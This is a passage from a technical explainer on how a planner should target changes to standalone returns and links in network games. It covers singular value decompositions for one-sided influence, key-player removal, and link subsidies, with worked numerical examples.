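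The prism of two linked triangles is an extreme case. Its lowest eigenvalue, −2, occurs twice, so the assumption of distinct eigenvalues fails and there is no single bottom component. The initial returns determine which combination of the two corresponding eigenvectors is best, however large the budget.

*Targeted Intervention in Random Graphs* (Brown and Patange, 2020) shows that the gap matters in the same way when the planner knows only how likely each link is.

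### Other externalities

One objection is that total payoff is often not proportional to the sum of squared actions. In a supplement to the article, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Supplement to "Targeting Interventions in Networks"*, consider adolescents who smoke more when their friends do but are harmed by other people's smoking. If each unit that someone else smokes costs a person γ, total payoff is

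½ Σ_i a_i² − (n − 1)γ Σ_i a_i

The solution to this case assumes that each player's weights sum to 1. The top component then has the same entry for every player, and the sum of actions depends only on that component. The formula for the other components does not change.

Along the top component, the planner now lowers everyone's return together if average smoking is below (n − 1)γ. If everyone smokes slightly more, the average person's own payoff rises in proportion to average smoking, while the harm from others rises in proportion to (n − 1)γ. Along the other components, the planner still increases the existing differences, because the squared term grows with inequality. The best policy can therefore discourage smoking in general while encouraging some of the heaviest smokers.

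With large budgets, the solution for this case makes no practical sense. The planner lowers the common return so far that smoking becomes negative, and the squared term makes negative smoking a benefit.

A planner who cares only about total activity does best to change each player's return in proportion to their Katz–Bonacich centrality, which equals influence centrality in a symmetric network. If each player's weights sum to 1, everyone gets the same change. On the mutual line at β = 0.5, the changes are in the proportions 3 : 4 : 3, close to the top component's 1 : 1.41 : 1. The two policies differ more when influence is weak. At β = 0.1, the proportions are 1.1 : 1.2 : 1.1, while the top component is unchanged.

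### Other costs

The quadratic cost is convenient because Σ y_i² is the same whether we add over players or over components. Galeotti and colleagues show that the result for small budgets holds for a much wider class of costs. The cost must depend only on the changes, treat all players alike and be zero when nothing changes. For small changes, it must also have no interaction between players, and marginal cost must start rising immediately. Any such function is close to a constant times Σ y_i² when the changes are small. This argument does not extend to the result for large budgets, because cost functions that agree near zero can differ greatly for larger changes.

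If costs are linear instead, with the constraint Σ |y_i| ≤ C, the planner does best by spending the whole budget on one player. Total payoff in the pupils' game is a convex function of the returns, so along any line segment of policies within the budget, it is highest at one of the ends. Only policies that spend the whole budget on one player never lie between the ends of such a segment.

With complements, let m_i be column i of M⁻¹. Spending C on player i raises the sum of squared actions by

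2C (a*·m_i) + C² (m_i·m_i)

With a small budget, the first term determines the best target, which is a player who affects people who are already active. With a large budget, the second term determines the best target. Galeotti and colleagues call the square root of m_i·m_i the player's welfare centrality, which in terms of components is √(Σ_ℓ A_ℓ (u_i^ℓ)²).

On the mutual line at β = 0.5, the welfare centrality is 1.87 for each end player and 2.45 for the middle player. The middle player is also the best target for every budget if initial returns are nonnegative. At β = 0.1 with initial returns of 2, 1 and 0, the best target is player 1 for budgets up to about 51 and player 2 for larger budgets.

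The supplement also explains why costs might be quadratic when the planner pays people money. Each node is a large group whose members choose whether to adopt something, such as a new technology, and differ in their cost of adopting it. A member who is almost indifferent needs only a tiny payment, and each further member needs slightly more. Moving the group's cutoff by y_i costs the sum of these payments, y_i²/2.

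This requires the planner to know each person's cost and pay exactly the amount needed. If the planner must pay each player i a constant rate y_i per unit of activity, the bill for that player is y_i a_i, where a_i is the equilibrium action. When initial returns are zero, the total bill is Σ_ℓ (1 − βλ_ℓ)â_ℓ², so a unit of money spent along component ℓ raises the sum of squared actions by 1/(1 − βλ_ℓ), the square root of A_ℓ. The components rank in the same order as before, but their returns differ less. On the mutual line at β = 0.5, the values are 3.41, 1 and 0.59 instead of 11.66, 1 and 0.34.

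In *Network Interventions*, Dasaratha and Shah (2026) use this ordinary kind of budget in a game where players also choose their links. They report that the best policies are starker than under a quadratic cost, and that the planner often uses only one type of subsidy.

### Unknown standalone returns

A planner may know who influences whom without knowing anyone's standalone return. Suppose the planner knows only the probability distribution of the returns and adds a fixed amount y_i to each. The players still know the actual returns when they choose. The expected total payoff is then

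w Σ_ℓ A_ℓ [(E(b̂_ℓ) + ŷ_ℓ)² + Var(b̂_ℓ)]

where E stands for the expected value and Var for the variance. Adding a fixed amount doesn't change the variance, so the planner should act as if the expected returns were the actual ones. If the expected returns on the mutual line are all 1, the best intervention with a budget of 1 at β = 0.5 is still (0.50, 0.70, 0.50), however uncertain the returns are. The result comes from the quadratic form of the payoff and would not hold for payoffs in general.

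The variances matter if the planner can change how returns vary while keeping their averages fixed. Actions respond most to shocks that hit everyone in the same direction when there are complements, and to shocks that hit neighbours in opposite directions when there are substitutes. If changing the variance costs the same in every direction, the best policy for pupils leaves the most variance along the top component, because their total payoff rises with variance. The best policy for residents clearing snow leaves the least variance along the bottom component, because the uncertainty that harms them most is when one street gets more service than expected and the next gets less.

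*Robust Market Interventions* (Galeotti, Golub and colleagues, 2024) also uses principal components to design interventions from imprecise information, in markets with many firms. The method requires large-scale complementarities among families of products, which allow a noisy measurement to reveal enough about the main components.

Another approach is to base payments on players' observed actions. Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh (2022), in *Dynamic interventions with limited knowledge in network games*, consider a regulator who knows β and G but not the standalone returns. The regulator pays player i β Σ_j g_ji a_j per unit of activity, which is the benefit to everyone else of another unit of i's action. The payments change as players gradually adjust their actions, and play converges to the actions that maximize total payoff. This works if the largest eigenvalue of β(G + Gᵀ) is below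 1 and there is no limit on the payments.

On the mutual line with β = 0.25 and standalone returns of 1, payment rates of 1, 1.5 and 1 bring about the welfare-maximizing actions (3, 4, 3). At β = 0.5, total payoff can grow without limit, so no actions maximize it, and the planner's problem is well defined only with a budget.

Shakarami and colleagues also measure welfare differently, leaving the regulator's payments out of total payoff. In this example, total payoff reaches 5 and the regulator pays out 12. If an intervention like those of Galeotti and colleagues produced the same changes in returns, total payoff would be 17, because the 12 would count as a benefit. Counting it makes sense for tutoring that makes an hour of study more productive, but a cash subsidy only moves money from the planner to the players.

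## How does the best intervention change when influence is one-sided?

In a symmetric network, money spent along a principal component moves actions along the same component. If influence runs mostly one way, the players who get the money and the players who respond to it can be different, so we need one set of directions for spending and another for actions.

The rest of the planner's problem stays the same. Completing the square uses only a pupil's own payoff, so that payoff is a_i²/2 at equilibrium whether or not influence is mutual. Total payoff is still w times the sum of squared actions, and the budget still limits Σ y_i² to C. Only the effect of returns on actions changes, though its formula is still a = M⁻¹(b + y).

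### Two players and one link

Suppose player 1 affects player 2 with strength 1.5 and nothing comes back, so that a_1 = b_1 and a_2 = b_2 + 1.5a_1. Both standalone returns start at zero, and the planner has a budget of 1. The table compares four ways to spend it:

| Use of the budget | Change in returns | Actions | Sum of squared actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on player 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
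| All on player 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Equal shares | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 1.77) | 3.625 |
| Best intervention | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, 1.79) | 4 |

The best intervention raises player 1's return twice as much as player 2's, and player 2's action then rises twice as much as player 1's. Player 1's return rises more because raising it increases both actions. Player 2's return still rises because small changes add little to a quadratic cost, and because player 2's action is higher, so a further rise adds more to its square.

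Now suppose the planner lowers player 1's return by 1 and raises player 2's by 2. Player 2's action rises by 2 directly but falls by 1.5 through player 1's influence, so the actions change by (−1, 0.5). This change is half as long as the change in returns, so its sum of squares is a quarter of what the planner spent.

The spending directions (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles, and so are the responses to them, (1, 2) and (−2, 1). Any spending plan is a combination of these two spending directions, and the planner can work out the effect of each part separately.

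### The singular value decomposition

Every square matrix has pairs of directions like these. The singular value decomposition writes M as USVᵀ, where the columns of U are the left singular vectors u^ℓ and the columns of V are the right singular vectors v^ℓ. The vectors in each set have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. S is a diagonal matrix that contains the singular values s_ℓ, none of which is negative. For each ℓ,

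Mv^ℓ = s_ℓ u^ℓ, and therefore M⁻¹u^ℓ = v^ℓ/s_ℓ

Spending along a left singular vector moves actions along the matching right singular vector, scaled by one over the singular value. In the two-player example, the singular values are ½ for the spending direction (2, 1) and 2 for (−1, 2).

Let b̂_ℓ and ŷ_ℓ be the parts of the standalone returns and the intervention along u^ℓ, and let â_ℓ be the part of the actions along v^ℓ. Then â_ℓ = (b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ)/s_ℓ, and total payoff is

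W = w Σ_ℓ A_ℓ (b̂_ℓ + ŷ_ℓ)², with A_ℓ = 1/s_ℓ²

This problem has the same form as the planner's problem for a symmetric network, but with different amplification factors, so the earlier formula for the best intervention still applies. The factor A_ℓ is largest for the smallest singular value, so if w is positive, a planner with a large budget spends nearly all of it along the corresponding left singular vector. If G is symmetric and the spectral radius of βG is below 1, then s_ℓ = 1 − βλ_ℓ, and the left and right singular vectors are both the principal components of G.

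Galeotti and colleagues include this extension in their supplement, but their account of the order is confusing. In both the 2019 preprint and the published text, they rank the singular values from largest to smallest and then state that a very large budget goes to the first principal component of M. Taken literally, this rule would have the planner in the two-player example spend along (−1, 2), where a unit of budget yields ¼ instead of 4. The published formula for the equilibrium also squares the returns, which must be a misprint because actions are linear in returns.

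The 2018 working paper by Galeotti and colleagues orders the components correctly, with the planner focusing less on those with larger singular values. A footnote in that paper suggests where the confusion came from. In a symmetric network of complements, the highest eigenvalue of G gives the smallest singular value of M, so the first component of G is the last component of M.

With the order corrected, the earlier results for small and large budgets carry over. If both standalone returns in the two-player example are 1, the bound on the budget implies that spending the whole budget along (2, 1) comes within 10% of the best total payoff once the budget exceeds about 0.18. With a budget of 1, the best change in returns is (0.89, 0.46), which raises total payoff from 3.63 to 10.99.

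### What the eigenvalues miss

Both eigenvalues of G in the two-player example are zero, so the symmetric formula 1/(1 − βλ)² gives a factor of 1 in every direction. A planner who relied on it would conclude that the network amplifies nothing and would miss a fourfold gain.

Eigenvalues depend only on influence that returns to its source, but the sum of squared actions also depends on influence that is passed on once and stops there.

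For a one-way link of any positive strength θ, let s be the larger singular value. The smaller one is then 1/s, and

s − 1/s = θ

The best spending is in the ratio s : 1, and the response is in the ratio 1 : s. The value of s is 2 at θ = 1.5 and about 5.19 at θ = 5. At θ = 5 the largest amplification factor, s², is therefore about 27, although the eigenvalues of the network matrix are still zero.

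The same thing happens in any network where no path of influence leads back to its starting point. If we list the players from the source downwards, M has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1 and the amplification factors multiply to 1. Unless the network has no links, at least one direction is amplified and at least one is damped. In the one-way chain with β = 0.5, the factors are about 2.15, 0.89 and 0.52.

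Eigenvalues can still be reliable when influence is asymmetric. Galeotti and colleagues point out that their method for symmetric networks extends to normal matrices, which satisfy GGᵀ = GᵀG. The eigenvalues can then be complex, but the factors are still 1/|1 − βλ|². In a normal network, each player's incoming and outgoing links have the same sum of squared weights. A one-way ring of equal links meets this condition, but a single one-way link doesn't, because one player only gives influence and the other only receives it.

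### The cost of averaging

Replacing each pair of asymmetric weights by their average, in order to use the symmetric theory, can overstate the effect of an intervention and give the wrong direction for it. In the two-player example, averaging turns the one-way link of 1.5 into a mutual link of 0.75. The predicted amplification factor is then 1/(1 − 0.75)² = 16, four times the true one. The recommended direction is (1, 1), which yields a factor of 3.625, below the 4 that the best direction yields.

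The forecast is therefore much worse than the policy, which loses only about 9% of the possible gain. With a mutual link of 0.75, a rise of 1 in both returns raises each player's action by 1 at first, then by a further 0.75, 0.56 and so on, for a total of 4. In the real network, player 2 reacts to player 1 once and the reactions stop.

Averaging never understates the largest amplification factor if the game is strictly monotone. Let x be a right singular vector of length 1 for the smallest singular value s of the real network's M. Then Mx has length s, so x·Mx is at most s. Since x·Mx is the same for the averaged network, the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged M is also at most s. Strict monotonicity makes this eigenvalue positive, so the averaged network's largest amplification factor is at least 1/s², which is the real network's largest factor.

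The error is small when influence is weak. At θ = 0.2, for example, the true factor is 1.22 and the averaged network gives 1.23. The two are close because, ignoring terms in β² and higher powers, the sum of squared actions depends on the network only through G + Gᵀ.

Stronger influence can make averaging wrong about the trend as well as the level. Take the one-way ring of three substitutes with strength θ, which is a normal network. The largest amplification factor is 1/(1 − θ + θ²), while the averaged network gives 1/(1 − θ/2)²:

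| Strength θ | True largest factor | Factor after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 3.31 |

A change that travels round this ring passes through three substitutes, so it comes back with the opposite sign. Above θ = 0.5 this reversal dominates, and stronger influence reduces what the planner can achieve. In the averaged network, changes can also travel back over each link, which hides the reversal.

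Averaging also fails for the gang and the business it extorts. If their influences are θ and −θ, the averages are zero, so averaging gives a factor of 1, as if neither influenced the other. The true factor is 1/(1 + θ²) in every direction. If returns start at zero, the planner therefore has no reason to prefer one player to the other, and at θ = 1 any intervention loses half its effect.

### Complements and substitutes without symmetry

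In a symmetric network, the principal components depend only on G, and β affects only how much each is amplified. Without symmetry, the singular vectors that take their place also depend on β. In the two-player network, the best intervention has a ratio of 1.1 to 1 when β is 0.2, 2 to 1 when it is 1.5, and 5.2 to 1 when it is 5. A planner who knows who influences whom but not how strongly therefore can't work out the right ratio.

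Galeotti and colleagues acknowledge that they can no longer say cleanly how complements and substitutes differ, and they leave the dependence on β for future work.

Part of the rule for symmetric influence still holds for complements. If all weights are nonnegative, β is positive and the spectral radius of βG is below 1, then M⁻¹ has no negative entries. Suppose the returns start at zero and a plan raises some players' returns and lowers others'. Replacing each reduction with an increase of the same size costs the same and cannot make any action smaller in absolute value, so the planner never needs to lower anyone's return.

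Suppose instead that actions are substitutes and player 1 discourages player 2 with strength 1.5. The singular values are still 2 and ½, but the best spending is now in the proportion 2 : −1, and actions move in the proportion 1 : −2. The planner still pushes neighbours in opposite directions, as in a symmetric network of substitutes. In a larger network with weak influence, the best direction is close to the eigenvector for the lowest eigenvalue of the averaged network, provided that eigenvalue occurs only once. In the one-way ring of three it occurs twice, and all plans whose changes add up to zero do equally well.

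Changing the units does not restore the rule either. A network in which pupils respond to their friends' average is rescalable, but changing the units changes Σ y_i² and Σ a_i², and the planner's problem depends on both sums.

When three pupils in a line have mutual friendships and respond to their friends' average with β = 0.5, the top eigenvector of G is (1, 1, 1). Splitting a budget of 1 equally raises the sum of squared actions by 4, while the best spending, (0.45, 0.77, 0.45), raises it by 4.25. Under the best spending, the pupils' actions rise in the proportions 0.54 : 0.64 : 0.54, so the middle pupil has a smaller share of the response than of the spending.

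### Hubs and authorities

The two sets of singular vectors have a natural interpretation in the model of opinions in *Optimal Influence Design in Networks* (Jeong and Shin, 2021). Each person starts with an opinion, which a designer with a limited budget can change at a quadratic cost. Each person then averages their opinion with their friends' opinions. The designer wants the final opinions to be as close as possible to a target.

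Jeong and Shin can't use the eigenvectors because averaging makes influence unequal even between mutual friends. They instead apply the singular value decomposition to the matrix T that turns initial opinions into final ones. T plays the same role as M⁻¹ in the network game, so its right singular vectors correspond to the left singular vectors of M, and its largest singular value corresponds to M's smallest.

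Jeong and Shin borrow the terms "hub" and "authority" from Jon Kleinberg's 1999 work on ranking web pages. A good hub spreads opinions to many good authorities, and a good authority takes up opinions from many good hubs. In the two-player game, player 1's hub score is twice player 2's, and player 2's authority score is twice player 1's.

In one example with five people, agent 4 has a higher hub score than agent 1 (0.39 against 0.30) but a lower authority score (0.41 against 0.50). The hub score is higher because both agents influence agent 3 equally and agent 4 also influences agent 5. Agent 1 is the better authority because agent 1 gives more weight to agent 3, who is the best hub in the network.

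The difference is extreme in a star network. Suppose five people listen only to the person in the centre, who adopts the average of their opinions. Changing the centre's opinion by 1 changes each of the other five by 1, so the sum of squared changes is 5. If the designer instead spends the same amount equally on the five, each changes by 0.45, which changes the centre by 0.45, a squared change of only 0.2. In the strongest direction, the centre is the only hub and the other five are the only authorities.

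Unlike a planner who maximizes total payoff, a designer who reaches the target has no use for a larger budget. Suppose everyone in the star starts with an opinion of 0, the target is 1 for everyone and the total budget is 5/6. The best plan moves the centre to 0.83 and each of the others to 0.17. After the exchange, the centre is at 0.17 and the others are at 0.83.

Jeong and Shin's general solution gives a direction with singular value s a weight of s/(s² + μ), where μ is the shadow price of the budget. The weight rises with s until s reaches √μ, then falls. With a larger budget, a direction that spreads opinions very well can need less of it than one that spreads them less well, because a small push is enough to reach the target.

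The circular definition of hubs and authorities also suggests a way to compute the best spending in a network game. We start with any plan that is not orthogonal to the best one and work out the actions it causes. We then score each player by adding up their effects on everyone's actions, with more weight on higher actions. If we use these scores as the next plan and repeat, the plan's direction approaches the best one.

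In the one-way chain with β = 0.5, one round from equal shares gives (0.60, 0.65, 0.48) after rescaling to length 1, and repeated rounds converge to (0.62, 0.66, 0.42). The first-round result is also the best plan for a very small budget when all standalone returns are equal.

Player 2, in the middle of the chain, gets the most money, even though player 1 has the most influence. Player 2's action is high because player 1 encourages it, so raising it further adds more to the sum of squares. The response is the mirror image of the intervention, (0.42, 0.66, 0.62).

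### A planner who wants the most activity

A government may want firms to do more research in total, or a school may want pupils to study more hours. Dasaratha and Shah use the sum of actions as an example of such an objective, though in their model a link is equally strong for both players. Total activity is easier to handle than total payoff because it is linear in the returns.

Let κ_j be player j's influence centrality, the sum of column j of M⁻¹. Adding up the equilibrium actions gives

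Σ_i a_i = Σ_j κ_j (b_j + y_j)

The marginal cost of changing player j's return is 2y_j. At the best plan, the ratio of κ_j to this cost must be the same for everyone, so y_j is proportional to κ_j. With a budget of C,

y_j = √C κ_j / √(Σ_i κ_i²)

and total activity rises by √C √(Σ_i κ_i²). This holds for any network in which M has an inverse, provided no limit on actions binds. The proportions do not depend on the initial returns or the size of the budget, so the planner doesn't need a singular value decomposition.

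This is the same as the earlier rule of spending in proportion to Katz–Bonacich centrality when the network is symmetric, but following that rule in an asymmetric network can direct money to the wrong end of it.

The influence centralities in the one-way chain with β = 0.5 are 1.75, 1.5 and 1, so a budget of 1 buys changes of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The table compares this plan with others. The last column assumes that the standalone returns start at zero:

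| Use of the budget | Change in returns | Rise in total activity | Rise in sum of squared actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on player 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| In proportion to activity | (0.40, 0.60, 0.70) | 2.29 | 1.99 |
| Equal shares | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 2.45 | 2.10 |
| In proportion to influence | (0.70, 0.60, 0.40) | 2.51 | 2.14 |
| Along the best singular vector | (0.62, 0.66, 0.42) | 2.50 | 2.15 |

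Here, spending in proportion to Katz–Bonacich centrality is worse than giving everyone the same amount. But the best plan is only about 2% better than equal shares, because the three centralities are not very different.

The advantage can be much larger. Suppose one trendsetter influences 99 other people with strength 0.5 and nobody else influences anyone. With equal standalone returns, the trendsetter is the least active person but has an influence centrality of 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, compared with 1 for everyone else. A budget of 1 raises total activity by about 51 if the planner raises standalone returns in proportion to influence centrality, 15 if the planner raises them equally, and 13 if the planner raises them in proportion to activity.

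Equal row sums make equal shares optimal in a symmetric network, but not in general. On the mutual line where pupils respond to their friends' average, every row adds up to 1, and at β = 0.5 everyone has the same Katz–Bonacich centrality. The influence centralities are 1.67, 2.67 and 1.67, so the best changes are in the proportions 5 : 8 : 5. The middle pupil has the most influence because the other two have no other friend and respond only to the middle pupil.

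With substitutes, some influence centralities can be negative. If player 1 discourages player 2 with strength 1.5, raising player 1's return by 1 lowers player 2's action by 1.5, so total activity falls by 0.5. The influence centralities are −0.5 and 1, so the planner should lower player 1's return by half as much as it raises player 2's. Suppose the standalone returns are 1 and 2, which give initial actions of 1 and 0.5. With a budget of 1, the planner changes the actions to about 0.55 and 2.07, and total activity rises from 1.5 to 2.62.

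The same column sums appear in the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinions, in which each person has a fixed internal opinion and expresses a weighted average of it and the opinions others express. *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions* (2025) shows that the overall expressed opinion is a weighted average of the internal ones, where each person's weight is the average of their column in the matrix that turns internal opinions into expressed ones.

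*Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks* (2023) proves that a campaign that can set only k people's internal opinions to zero lowers the average expressed opinion most by choosing the people with the highest products of weight and internal opinion. Calculating the weights exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people, which is too slow for large networks, so the paper estimates them by random sampling.

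The rule also applies to a planner who can set a few players' standalone returns to zero and wants to minimize total activity. Setting player j's return to zero lowers the total by κ_j b_j. In the one-way chain with standalone returns of 1, 2 and 1, the reductions are 1.75, 3 and 1, so a planner who can choose only one player should choose player 2, even though player 1 has more influence per unit.

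## What if the planner can change the network, or does not know it?

A police force that arrests a gang member changes the network, which the planner in the last two sections could not do. Ballester and colleagues ask whose removal would lower total activity the most, and call this person the key player.

### Removing one player

If the planner removes player i, the other players behave as they would if player i stayed and always chose zero. The planner could also get player i to choose zero by cutting that player's standalone return far enough, so we can treat a removal as a cut in one return.

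Let m_ij be the entry of M⁻¹ in row i and column j. Cutting b_i by one unit lowers player i's own action by m_ii, and it lowers total activity by κ_i, the player's influence centrality. A cut of a_i/m_ii brings the action to zero, so total activity falls by

a_i κ_i / m_ii

Golub uses "keyness" for κ_i alone, but removing a player amounts to a larger cut if the player is more active. The cut is smaller if m_ii is high, because network feedback then helps lower the player's action.

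If the network is symmetric and every standalone return is 1, a_i and κ_i both equal the player's Katz–Bonacich centrality k_i, and the fall in total activity is

k_i² / m_ii

Ballester and colleagues call this the player's intercentrality. It is the total weight of the walks that pass through player i, and they prove the result by counting these walks. Multiplying the total weight of walks into i by the total weight of walks out of i would count a walk once for each visit to i, and dividing by m_ii corrects for the repeats.

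In the mutual line with β = 0.5, the intercentrality is 3²/1.5 = 6 for each end player and 4²/2 = 8 for the middle player. Without the middle player, the other two have no neighbours and choose 1 each. The total then falls from 10 to 2, a drop of 8, matching the middle player's intercentrality.

Uniform competition among all players doesn't change who the key player is. Total activity is then bK/(1 + γK), which rises with K, the sum of centralities, so the removal that lowers K the most still lowers activity the most.

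### Eleven players

The key player is not always the most active one. Ballester and colleagues give an example with two groups of five players, where all players in the same group are linked to each other. Player 1 belongs to neither group and is linked to two members of each. Player 2 is one of the four players linked to player 1, and player 3 is one of the six who are not. All standalone returns are 1.

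| | Centrality, β = 0.1 | Intercentrality, β = 0.1 | Centrality, β = 0.2 | Intercentrality, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Player 2 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Player 3 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Player 2 has the most links and the highest centrality at both values of β. At β = 0.1, player 2 is the key player. At β = 0.2, the key player is player 1, because long walks count for more and many of them go from one group to the other through player 1. Removing player 1 disconnects the two groups, and everyone left chooses 5, so total activity falls from 91.67 to 50.

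A planner who can remove two players may do better by choosing them as a pair than by removing the key player and then the key player in the remaining network. At β = 0.2, the one-at-a-time method removes players 1 and 2, and total activity falls to 35. Ballester and colleagues report that the best pair is players 2 and 7, who belong to different groups. Removing them lowers the total to about 24.

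Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, explain why removing one player at a time can go wrong. For a group S, the planner needs cuts that bring every member's action to zero together, and total activity falls by

κ_S · ([M⁻¹]_SS)⁻¹ a_S

where the subscripts keep only the rows and columns of the group's members. The closer the connections within the group, the smaller this is for given centralities, because many walks pass through several members and the planner can only remove each walk once. Players 1 and 2 have a direct link, while players 2 and 7 don't.

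With complements, each removal destroys fewer additional walks the more players have already been removed. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, for problems of this kind, choosing players one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, and here it achieves 84%.

### The key player in the one-way chain

Ballester and colleagues assume symmetric influence in their main analysis, but in a remark they give the formula for asymmetric networks, k_i κ_i / m_ii. This is the general formula above with every return set to 1. In the one-way chain with β = 0.5, every m_ii is 1 because no walk returns to its start:

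| Player | Activity k_i | Influence κ_i | Fall in total activity if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

The middle player is the key player but is neither the most active nor the most influential. Removing player 1 takes away the most influence but little activity, and removing player 3 does the reverse. A planner who used the symmetric formula k_i²/m_ii would remove player 3 and forgo more than a fifth of the possible reduction.

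Ballester and colleagues also consider a planner who holds one player's action at a chosen level s instead of removing the player. Total activity then changes by κ_i(s − a_i)/m_ii. In the chain, holding a player's action at 3 raises the total by 3.5 for player 1, 2.25 for player 2, and 1.25 for player 3. Player 1 is therefore the best person to recruit, even though player 2 is the best to remove.

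All of this assumes the rest of the network stays the same. Kor, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* that offenders may form new ties after an arrest and that someone else may take over as leader.

### Adding and removing links

Sun and colleagues extend the trick of treating a removal as a cut in returns to every change in the network. Suppose the weights change from g_ij to ĝ_ij, and let a′ be the new equilibrium. We can split player i's new best response into two parts:

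a_i′ = [b_i + β Σ_j (ĝ_ij − g_ij) a_j′] + β Σ_j g_ij a_j′

This is the best response in the old network for a player whose standalone return is the part in brackets. Any change in links therefore has the same effect as some change in returns, and only the players whose rows of G change need a new return.

For example, the mutual line with β = 0.25 has the equilibrium (1.43, 1.71, 1.43). Adding a link of weight 1 between the two end players makes a triangle in which everyone chooses 2. Keeping the line and raising both end players' returns by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 leads to the same actions. But we need to know the new equilibrium to work out the right change in returns.

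Sun and colleagues assume symmetric links of weight 0 or 1, and they note that their results extend to weighted, directed networks. The argument above never uses symmetry. For a single one-way link of weight w, through which player j starts to affect player i, it gives a rise in total activity of

β w κ_i a_j / (1 − β w m_ji)

The best new link therefore tends to run from an active player to an influential one. The denominator accounts for feedback, since m_ji is the influence that player i already has on player j. In the one-way chain with β = 0.5 and w = 1, a shortcut from player 1 to player 3 adds only 0.5 to the total of 4.25, while each of the three links back up the chain adds 1.75. A weak new link adds the most if it runs from player 3, the most active, to player 1, the most influential.

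Sun and colleagues also study a planner who joins two separate communities with one mutual link. The best player to connect in each community need not have the highest centrality, because a high m_ii helps too. Extra activity that crosses the link spreads through the community and returns to the linked player, who passes some of it back across. For a given centrality, a high m_ii makes a player better to link but less valuable to remove.

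### Changing returns and links together

Kor and colleagues give the planner one budget for changing both returns and network weights. Changing returns uses Σ_i y_i² of the budget, as in the earlier budget problem, and changing the weights uses a constant times the sum of their squared changes. The weights must stay symmetric and between zero and a cap w̄. The cap is low enough that feedback cannot grow without bound in any network the planner chooses. The planner maximizes total payoff in the pupils' game.

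If all standalone returns start at zero, the planner first changes the links, then spends the remaining budget along the component with the largest amplification factor. With complements this factor is 1/(1 − βλ_1)², so the planner changes links to raise λ_1. If u is the top component, a small increase in the link between i and j raises λ_1 in proportion to u_i u_j. The best change in a link's weight is therefore proportional to u_i u_j, as long as the weight stays strictly between its limits.

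With complements, all the entries of u have the same sign, so the planner strengthens every link, especially those between central players. With substitutes, the bottom component replaces u, and the planner strengthens links between players whose entries in it have opposite signs and weakens links between players whose entries have the same sign.

With a large enough budget, the initial network stops mattering. Changing every link from one limit to the other costs a fixed amount, while the returns can absorb any amount of money, so eventually the planner simply builds the network with the largest amplification factor:

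- With complements, this is the complete network, with every weight at the cap.
- With substitutes, the planner divides the players into two equal sides (or as equal as possible), sets every link between the sides to the cap and removes every link within a side.

Kor and colleagues simulate eight players in a star network whose link weights start at 0.5 and are capped at 1. With β = 0.05, the weights rise steadily as the budget grows, and the network becomes complete at a budget between 35 and 40. With β = −0.05, some weights fall and then rise again, and the best division of the players jumps from one against seven at a budget of 34 to two against six at 35, three against five at 43 and four against four at 59.

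Even when everyone starts with the same return, choosing who goes on which side is NP-hard, because it amounts to dividing people into two equal groups with the most existing link weight between them.

When the planner can change the network as well as returns, their formula for large budgets implies that total payoff in the eight-player example approaches about 2.1 times what changing returns alone could achieve if β = 0.05, and about 1.4 times if β = −0.05.

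Except with substitutes and an odd number of players, large budgets also make payoffs equal, because every player has the same position in the final network. Moderate budgets can make payoffs less equal. In an example with five players and complements, payoff shares initially range from 18.8% to 21.7%. They range from 16.8% to 21.9% with a budget of 4, and all equal 20% with a budget of 8.

Without symmetry, the planner should treat the two directions of a link differently. A small rise in g_ij lowers the smallest singular value of M in proportion to u_i v_j, where u is now the best spending direction and v the response to it. In the earlier example, with a one-way link of strength 1.5, u is proportional to (2, 1) and v to (1, 2). Adding a weak link back from player 2 to player 1 therefore lowers the singular value about four times as much as strengthening the existing link by the same amount.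 A link back of strength 0.1 raises the largest amplification factor from 4 to 5.65, while adding 0.1 to the existing link raises it to 4.33.

The complete network is still best for large budgets with complements, because raising any weight never lowers an entry of M⁻¹. The argument for substitutes relies on the lowest eigenvalue, so it doesn't carry over. Kor and colleagues also mention work by Li (2023) on designing weighted and directed networks under complementarities.

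### When players choose their own links

Governments can usually influence the strength of a friendship or a research partnership only by making it more attractive. In the model of Dasaratha and Shah, each player i chooses an action and an investment h_ij in the link with every other player j. The link's weight is g_ij = h_ij + h_ji, the same for both players, and investing costs f h_ij²/2. Each unit of weight also gives both players an intrinsic value t_ij, which is positive for pupils who enjoy each other's company and negative for those who would rather avoid each other. Actions are complements.

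The planner can pay each player a rate per unit of action and a rate σ_ij per unit of link weight, within a fixed total. The goal can be any function that increases with everyone's action. Player i's best investment is

h_ij = (β a_i a_j + t_ij + σ_ij) / f

Suppose β = 0.1, f = 1, two pupils each study 2 hours, and the planner pays no link subsidies yet. Offering one of them a tiny link subsidy ε raises the link's weight by ε, which raises each pupil's marginal benefit from studying by 0.1 × 2 × ε = 0.2ε. Paying each of them 0.2ε per hour of study does the same thing directly, so both policies lead to the same actions. Their costs differ:

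| Intrinsic value of the link | Weight of the link | Cost of the link subsidy | Cost of the action subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2ε | 0.8ε |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8ε | 0.8ε |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4ε | 0.8ε |

A link subsidy is paid on the whole link, including the part that the pupils would have formed anyway for company. It is therefore more expensive when the pupils like each other, because more of the link would exist without it.

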